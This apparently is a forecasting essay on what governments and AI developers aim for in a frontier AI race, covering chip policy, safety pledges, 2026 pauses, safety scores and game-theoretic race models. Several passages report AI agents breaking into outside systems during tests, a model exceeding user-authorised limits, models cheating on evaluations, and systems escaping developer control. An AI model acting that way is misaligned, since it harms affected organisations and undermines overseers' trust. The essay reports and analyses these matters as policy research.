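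China's treatment of foreign chips is more revealing because China gave something up. In 2025, regulators reportedly told companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, so the companies lost computing power they wanted, while Chinese chipmakers gained customers. In January 2026, Chinese customs reportedly blocked the H200 as well, though Beijing then approved some orders. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have had a strong reason to take every chip it could get. Still, the refusals may have been partly a negotiating tactic, and China lost less by refusing a weak chip than it would by refusing Nvidia's best.

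China also lets its companies publish their strongest models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has urged other countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. This looks like a bid for customers and influence. It is weaker evidence that China isn't racing, because a country that is behind gives away little by publishing its models and can stop once it catches up.

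China's domestic rules are limited evidence of what its government wants from frontier AI development. Companies must register public generative AI services and pass a security assessment, so the Party evidently accepts some delay to keep control over content. But the 2023 generative AI measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous system without breaking them.

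The racing view has some support in official texts too. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong* AI, which translators render as either "general", as in human-level general intelligence, or "general-purpose", which could describe any chatbot. The state backs a research institute in Beijing devoted to general AI, and officials have reportedly told leading researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The best argument for this view may be that China has too few good chips to race openly, so its present restraint doesn't show what it would do with more.

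A rough calculation shows how these observations might combine. The chances below are illustrative guesses.

| Observation | Chance if racing | Chance if pursuing adoption and self-reliance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets for adoption but not for frontier capability | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Continued release of open-weight models | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Limits on buying Nvidia's chips | 15% | 50% | 0.30 |
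| Heavy spending on domestic chips | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

If we start from even odds, all four pieces of evidence together reduce the chance of racing to about 9%. If we treat the refusals as partly a negotiating tactic and raise the 15% to 30%, the chance is 17%. The evidence therefore favours the adoption view, but the result depends heavily on the single estimate for refusals.

The US-China dialogue does little to change this. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry said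 only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, China's refusal to adopt the term isn't a refusal to build superintelligence. The content of the talks is little better as evidence of either government's aims, because a country racing to build superintelligence would also want to prevent a misunderstanding from causing a war. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called more broadly for AI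 to remain "under human control" (quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026). Agreeing to inspections of data centres would be stronger evidence that a government isn't racing, because a racing government would have much more to lose from them.

Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi also described competition with America as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, not one with winners and losers. He said this as a guest at the White House, so it deserves about as much weight as any other diplomatic speech.

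Much of the evidence also fits a Chinese government that wants superintelligence but doubts it is close. Such a government would pursue AI adoption now and could change course quickly after a breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary changes course in mid-2026. A modeller who treats present behaviour as a permanent aim would miss this possibility, which is a reason to record what China wants separately from what would convince it that a race had started.

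The clearest way to tell the views apart would be to see what Beijing does when frontier training and adoption need the same chips. If it ordered companies to pool their chips for one large training run and made paying customers wait, that would be strong evidence of racing. Outsiders might notice shortages at Chinese cloud companies, transfers of senior researchers to a single project, and an end to open releases. An end to open releases isn't enough alone, because China might stop publishing models that criminals could misuse. Beijing's response to an American offer of unlimited quantities of Nvidia's newest chips would also help distinguish the views. A racing government would buy as many as it could afford, while one that cared more about self-reliance would cap imports to protect Huawei.

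### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules of the three. Duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. But in 2026 the EU postponed duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Its aim of protecting citizens had conflicted with its aim of reducing the burden on business, and it gave businesses at least a delay. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to a scenario about frontier developers, stayed in force.

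It is uncertain whether the Commission will enforce the EU's requirements for AI developers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht expects developers to ask the American government for help whenever a requirement becomes a serious nuisance. A large fine for an American company would be good evidence of what the EU wants if the Commission upheld it after Washington threatened tariffs. A small fine, or a company's voluntary promise to do better, would be consistent with almost any view of the EU's aims.

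The EU also wants its own computing power. The Commission plans to raise €20 billion for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Even if five are built and each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, the total would be 1.25 million H100e, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. That would help European researchers and companies but wouldn't put Europe in the lead. European leaders may still have that ambition, because 27 governments with tight budgets may be unable to pay for more.

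### What middle powers can choose

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, recommends four approaches for countries that can't match the superpowers. They can specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places.

The Netherlands is a specialist, thanks to ASML's lithography machines. This gives it some influence but not much protection. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order giving it control within weeks.

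The United Arab Emirates has aligned with the United States. Its leading AI company, G42, sold its Chinese investments and began removing Huawei equipment, and Washington later approved large exports of chips to the UAE. Abu Dhabi now hosts a branch of OpenAI's Stargate project.

Finland hosts LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, and shares its cost and use with the EU and a group of European countries. LUMI runs on American chips, so sharing it has reduced Finland's costs more than its dependence on American suppliers.

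India hedges between the United States and China. It works closely with American technology companies, but in 2025 its technology minister said India would host models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on Indian servers. India also hosted the BRICS summit where Xi proposed the open-source community.

These choices depend on what the superpowers want. If both restrict access to their best models, a country has to pick a patron and show that it can keep secrets. If both mainly want to sell, it can deal with each of them, as India does. The hardest case, according to AI Frontiers, is one where America restricts its models and China gives cheaper ones away. A country that chose China could then be shut out of the most capable systems just as they became essential to its security.

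Leicht, who also wrote the AI Frontiers commentary, doubts that middle powers can do much to change how the superpowers develop AI. Europe's best tool is setting conditions for selling in its market, but he thinks this works best when few politicians are paying attention and officials can settle the details before anyone powerful objects. AI is now too prominent for that. He also thinks no American government would let foreigners dictate what it builds. A coalition could threaten to sabotage American digital infrastructure, as two AI safety organisations have proposed, but each member would gain by abandoning the others. Leicht would rather middle powers prepared for misuse of AI and for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to foreign companies.

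He makes an exception for countries that are important to the chip supply. He writes that they have real leverage and might use it if the next few years went badly enough, even though doing so would be "economically suicidal".

Forethought sees more room for middle powers to bargain, because America needs its allies to beat China. Its plan relies on them threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington won't share frontier AI. They could also host data centres in return for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in AI companies. Later they might demand a way to disable American data centres if Washington broke its word. Forethought admits that the threat to turn to China is far outside what politicians now consider, and that middle powers lose leverage as America pulls ahead. The threat also works only if China would share its best models and the country making it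 could cope without American protection.

Recent pressure has mostly come from Washington. Senators have proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, and countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions under the November rule. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These cases support Leicht's argument, although the senators' proposal also implies that Dutch and Japanese cooperation matters.

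The two arguments are also partly about different things, getting access to American AI and changing how America develops it. Access is easier to get, since American companies profit from foreign customers. A modeller could reasonably give middle powers some influence over access and very little over the pace of training. The model should also include a small chance that countries that supply chips cut off the supply, and that chance should increase if their economies collapse.

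### Coding the aims

The table lists assumptions based on this evidence for a scenario that runs to the end of 2028. The ranges are illustrative. For the United States, China and the EU, each range is the chance that the aim would prevail if it conflicted with the others, and the midpoints add up to 100%. Each smaller country has one entry, the chance that it keeps to its present course under pressure.

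| Government | Aim | Probability | Evidence that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep China away from the frontier, even at the cost of trade | 30–50% | Up if the November rule survives the trade talks and officials refuse most licences |
| United States | Sell American technology and protect trade deals | 40–60% | Up if Trump suspends the rule or approves better chips for China |
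| United States | Restrain frontier development for safety | 5–15% | Up if a law or order penalises a company that fails an audit |
| China | Reach superintelligence first | 10–30% | Up if the state pools companies' chips for one training run |
| China | Spread adoption and become self-reliant | 50–70% | Up if it caps imports of Nvidia's newest chips when offered them |
| China | Keep political control, even with weaker AI | 10–30% | Up if it limits internal research or accepts foreign inspectors |
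| EU | Enforce its rules on frontier models despite American pressure | 10–30% | Up if it upholds a large fine after a tariff threat |
| EU | Help European business, with lighter rules | 45–65% | Up if it also delays the duties for general-purpose models |
| EU | Build independent compute and models | 15–35% | Up if governments pay for far more than five gigafactories |
| Netherlands | Follow American chip controls despite lost sales | 70–90% | Down if it refuses a request or renews licences for China |
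| UAE | Keep American chips over ties with China | 75–90% | Down if Huawei equipment returns to its data centres |
| Finland | Keep investing in shared European computing | 80–95% | Down if it leaves a joint project for a deal with an American company |
| India | Keep using both American and Chinese AI | 60–80% | Down if it bans Chinese models in return for American access |

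## Establishing what companies are trying to do

Companies publish more about their plans than governments do because they have to attract customers, staff and investors, and much of what they publish is advertising for the same reason. A developer that delayed a model because it was short of chips might well describe the delay as caution. Forecasters can apply the same test they use for governments and ask how much more likely an action would be if the company really had the supposed aim than if it didn't. The answer depends on the company's circumstances, which differ a lot even among developers with similar models.

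### How seven developers differ

The table compares five American developers with two that publish their models' parameters, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The last column follows the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. (xAI is the developer that Epoch AI lists as SpaceXAI.)

| Company | Release of models | Main sources of money | Compute | Safety framework |
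|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Best ones closed, a few others open-weight | Investors and customers | Rents nearly all | Published |
| Anthropic | Closed | Investors and customers | Rents nearly all | Published |
| Google | Best ones closed, smaller ones open-weight | Advertising and cloud profits | Owns it, and rents some to others | Published |
| Meta | Open-weight until 2026, now mixed | Advertising profits | Owns most | Published |
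| xAI | Best ones closed, some older ones open-weight | Elon Musk's SpaceX and its investors | Owns most | Published |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | Began with money from a Chinese hedge fund | Limited by export controls | None |
| Mistral | Mostly open-weight | Investors and customers | Rents, and is building its own | No full one |

Release policy affects how long a leader's advantage lasts, because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model on the day it comes out. If an open-weight developer is six months behind the leader, the leader will have most capabilities to itself for about six months at most. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model, so it can do little about a danger it discovers after release.

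A developer's sources of money matter most when something goes wrong. If a market crash halved outside investment but left advertising profits unchanged, a developer that gets 60% of its budget from investors would lose 30% of its budget, while one that pays for AI out of advertising would lose nothing. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. It can now raise money from many more people, but it also has to worry about its share price.

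Google has a reserve of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. Its AI lab uses only about a third of the company's chips, so in an emergency Google could roughly triple the lab's compute without buying more. Anthropic rents some of Google's other chips, so it might lose compute when the lab gained it, unless its contract prevented this.

### Who signed the EU's code

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most advanced models. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories gave this picture:

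| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (TechRepublic, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). xAI said it supported AI safety, but it called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright rules as an over-reach (Legal60, *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*).

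A company that cared only about profit would have had good reasons to sign the EU code of practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that refused still had to obey the AI Act, and did so without the legal certainty that signing offered (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). But the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so Meta could hope for support in Washington if it refused.

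Open-weight release alone doesn't explain Meta's refusal, because Mistral also releases open-weight models and signed everything. But Mistral is based in Paris and can't easily risk a quarrel with European regulators. TechInformed reported that no company based in China was among the first signatories. When all the companies from one country make the same choice, the cause is more likely to be something they share than each company's own aims.

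Suppose that a company planning strict safety practices would sign 90% of the time, and one that mainly wanted lenient treatment from the regulator would sign 75% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a signature would raise the chance that the company is strict to only 55%, while a refusal would lower it to 29%. A refusal is probably weaker evidence than this. In the Future of Life Institute's rankings a year later, Meta, which had refused to sign, came fourth of nine, while Mistral, which had signed every chapter, came last. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, but the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

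The signatures are more useful for forecasting legal trouble. Meta has to prove its compliance in some other way, so it is more likely than OpenAI to have an early dispute with the Commission.

A choice that costs a company money is better evidence of its aims than one that does not. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military work since 2024. All four therefore seem to be responding to the same demand from defence customers, but Anthropic has at least one limit it will give up revenue to keep.

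### Anthropic's rule for pausing

Some companies have published what they would do if a race became dangerous, and modellers can use these statements as reaction rules. The clearest example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Under version 3.0, whether Anthropic has to pause depends on its rivals.

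The commitment to pause covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to delay development and deployment as long as necessary to do this, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

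Together with two further commitments about competitors, this gives the following rule. The last row is the case that the commitments leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads every competitor | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, can show that risk is contained | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
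| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor can't show that risk is contained | No promise to delay |

In a close race, the last row may well be the usual one. Anthropic argues for leaving it open because, if Anthropic stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds another reason for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to announce crossing one.

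The wording makes a pause harder to start than to end. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" of its lead before it has to stop, but it can resume as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant. When it is unsure where its rivals are, it has no duty to wait. The rule depends only on the closest rival. If three competitors are three, five and nine months behind, the lead is three months. Anthropic hasn't said whether that would be significant, so a modeller should try several thresholds. The duty to pause could end overnight if the model were stolen or if a rival close behind released an open-weight model.

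Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and can't yet show that it is safe. The modeller gives a 15% chance that Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, and a 10% chance that all its close rivals have better safeguards that they can demonstrate. Anthropic is then committed to a delay in 25% of cases. If it would choose to pause in a fifth of the others, the total chance of a pause is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40%. (These figures are only an illustration.)

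Voluntary pauses belong in the calculation because Anthropic has since clarified, in April, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The July version of the policy keeps the condition about Anthropic's lead but adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because its rivals' models are also risky, it must get the risk report approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

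Modellers would have been wrong to give the original pledge a 100% chance of producing a pause. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on his LessWrong post objects that the policy could have said from the start that it was conditional on other companies, and that the change is therefore massive. The pledge was weaker than its wording, but Anthropic still weakened its commitment by changing that wording, because breaking an unconditional promise would have been more embarrassing.

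Anthropic has also changed its definition of what triggers the rule. In April it specified that AI would have to double the overall rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Under that definition, AI could do most of the research at Anthropic without triggering the rule, provided that research was also getting harder.

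### Similar clauses at other companies

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The other companies' conditions work differently from Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year, Google DeepMind made its adoption of some measures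 conditional on other developers adopting similar ones. The test in Meta's framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that rivals' models already posed might not count. Companies have revised these documents since, so a modeller should check the current text before using any clause.

Because of these differences, a scenario has to track something different for each company. For Anthropic, this is how far behind its closest rival is. For OpenAI, it is the date when somebody, possibly a company far behind the frontier, releases a dangerous model without good safeguards. For Google, it is the number of other developers that have adopted a measure.

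### The pauses of 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The four largest American developers responded quite differently.

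| Company | What it paused or delayed | What it said about a slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run until August 28; more training and testing in September; the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Made the call and promised to admit evaluators |
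| Meta | A Muse model, over safety and security | Suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary |
| Google | No comparable pause that it announced | Its AI lab's chief executive had earlier said he would support a pause |

(OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press and Reuters reported the later ones. Anthropic's come from its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and ETV Bharat reported Meta's.)

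All the companies heard the call for a slower pace, but OpenAI and Anthropic also had to deal with their own escaped agents. A company with no interest in safety might also stop training such a system, because it could expect lawsuits and investigations, so the August pauses are weak evidence that either company wants to go slower in general. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger loss for OpenAI than the pause, but the model didn't reliably stay within the limits users had authorised, which customers would have disliked anyway. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 19, less than two months later.

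Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Under its published rule, we would expect this if the company wants everyone to slow down together and sees little point in stopping alone. We would also expect it if the company wanted to look responsible before its share sale without losing customers. The best evidence for the first explanation is what Anthropic has done without waiting for others. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz) reports that a second essay by Amodei, in the autumn, set out what AI legislation should include and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards it. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI more cautiously, as allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so admitting outsiders will soon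 be weaker evidence of what a company itself wants.

Meta's position on a slowdown is easy to explain without assuming it has an unusual view of risk. A slowdown that binds everyone preserves the current ranking, which suits a leader better than a company trying to catch up. Yet Meta delayed its own model, so it is willing to wait when it sees a problem in its product. Google's restraint is harder to judge. It gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on September 30, possibly because of safety concerns, a shortage of chips or pressure from the American government.

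Government pressure caused some delays that year. In June, days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The department later restricted an OpenAI model as well. An analyst looking only at release dates might have mistaken the resulting delays for caution by the companies.

A modeller can infer little from a company's support for a pause in principle. The Future of Life Institute reported that by the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all endorsed the option of a pause. But they wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under identical terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals didn't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

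None of the summer's pauses followed from Anthropic's rule about its lead, since the company had apparently not declared any AI model highly capable. A forecasting model based only on published policies would have predicted no pauses in 2026, so it also needs to include the chance of an incident that stops training. If a developer has a 50% chance each year of an incident that stops training for three weeks, it loses an average of one and a half weeks a year, which hardly changes a projection. But if one in ten of those pauses lasts six months, the average loss rises to about 2.7 weeks, and about half of that comes from the long pauses. The modeller should therefore run some scenarios with a long pause instead of slowing every scenario slightly.

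### What safety scores measure

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent broad comparison of companies' safety practices. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0, and then averaged the six area scores.

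| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | No |
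| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Perhaps careless companies avoid surveys, but not answering also lowers a company's score, because answering is itself an indicator and reviewers can't give credit for practices they don't know about. Signing the EU code is another indicator, so the index isn't independent evidence of what a signature means. Companies can also earn credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute itself organised.

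Letter grades hide some differences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, but OpenAI is 0.02 points short of a C+ and Google DeepMind only just avoided a C-. The institute can't verify companies' claims, and it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some indicators, since a developer can't monitor how people use a model that they run on their own computers, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no full safety framework.

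The evidence also predates the summer's incidents. In December, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests models instead of company practices. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's latest models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Open-weight models generally did worse.

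A single safety score therefore cannot represent a company's behaviour in a scenario. The governance grade is probably the most relevant part of the index for judging whether a company would stop a dangerous project, although it describes who could stop the project, not whether they would. Gray Swan's results are more useful for questions about accidents, because they measure how the models behave.

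### When a company changes its strategy

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, up to Llama 4 in 2025. In April 2026 it replaced them with Muse Spark, a closed model. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the American government to lower barriers for open models. A forecaster who had classified Meta as a permanent open-weight developer would have been wrong by April, and changing the classification to "closed" would have been partly wrong by August.

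A simple way to represent this is to give each company a chance of switching with every major release. If *a* is the chance that an open developer closes its next model and *b* the chance that a closed one opens its next, the chance that a developer that is open today will be open after *n* releases is

*b*/(*a* + *b*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ.

With *a* at 30% and *b* at 10%, the chance is 70% after one release, 52% after two and 41% after three, and eventually settles at 25%. In a model with fixed types, it would stay at 100%.

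The chances of switching should depend on the company's circumstances. A company loses less by publishing its models when it is behind and earns its money elsewhere, as Meta did from advertising. It has more to lose once its models are good enough to sell or dangerous enough to attract regulators. Meta's history is far too short to estimate these chances precisely, so a modeller might set *a* at 10% while a developer is more than six months behind the leader and 50% once it is within three months, then check how much the results change with other values.

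Meta may instead have settled on keeping its best models closed and publishing others, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma. In that case, it didn't switch back in August, its next flagship will probably be closed, and outsiders will get only weaker models. If Meta is moving back and forth, the next flagship could be open or closed. Whether Meta publishes that model's parameters will help to show which explanation is right, and until then a scenario should include both possibilities.

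Safety policies can change in the same way. Anthropic's original pause commitment lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. If such commitments last 29 months on average and are equally likely to change in any month, the chance that the current commitment survives another two years is e^(−24/29), or 44%. One change is very little evidence, so a range of 25–75% would be reasonable. In a scenario that runs to the end of 2028, Anthropic's current commitment should have a substantial chance of changing before it applies.

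The switches below seem worth testing in a scenario that runs to that date. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Company | Present strategy | Possible switch | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pauses some work after incidents | Relaxes safeguards because a rival has none | 15–35% |
| Anthropic | Promises to pause only under conditions about its rivals | Changes those conditions | 25–75% |
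| Google | Gives its AI lab about a third of its chips | Gives it more than half | 20–40% |
| Meta | Keeps its best model closed | Publishes its best model | 15–40% |
| xAI | Accepts only the EU code's safety chapter | Withdraws from it | 10–30% |
| DeepSeek | Publishes its best models | Keeps its best model closed | 25–50% |
| Mistral | Publishes most of its models | Keeps most new ones closed | 20–40% |

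## Calculating how unequal rivals respond to one another

Anthropic's promise to pause depends on its lead over its rivals, who may be watching Anthropic to decide how fast to go. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations like this, in which each side's best choice depends on what the others choose. A modeller can use it to turn assumptions about actors' resources and aims into rules for how each actor reacts to the others.

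### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A player is anyone who makes a decision in the model, such as a government or a company. A strategy is what the player chooses, or its plan for choosing. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, counting everything it cares about. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

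Suppose two governments face a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better whatever the other government does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a rushed system might escape its developer's control. A government that expects its rival to hold back should now hold back too, since mutual restraint is worth 3, but one that expects its rival to race should still race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the result depends on what each government expects of the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes superintelligence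 better, because an AI system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control.

The outcome changes again if one government values racing alone at 4 and the other at 2. The first will race whatever the second does, and the second will race in response. A modeller who gave both governments the average value of 3 would wrongly conclude that both might hold back.

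### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works safely is the winning team's *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

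A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *S*, the follower can reason as follows:

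1. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*) × *S*.
2. To overtake, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *S* − *D*. Its payoff is then also just below *S* − *D*.
3. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *S* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *S*, which means that *S* is greater than *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *D*/*e* without being overtaken by the follower, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. Choosing less than this maximum would add risk without improving the leader's chance of winning.

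For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The follower gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing and slightly less than 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the follower would get 0.35 by losing and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

Armstrong and colleagues' answer, *D*/*e*, isn't the only equilibrium. A follower that is going to lose has nothing at stake in its own safety level, so it might as well choose zero. The leader would then have to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay in front. The published answer is the safest of these equilibria. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) provides a good reason to prefer *D*/*e*. It adds some luck to the race, which gives the race a single equilibrium, and shows that the leader's safety approaches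 *D*/*e* as the luck becomes negligible.

### The effect of more teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. When µ is 1, a team that abandons all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the weakest possible team and the strongest. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

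| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

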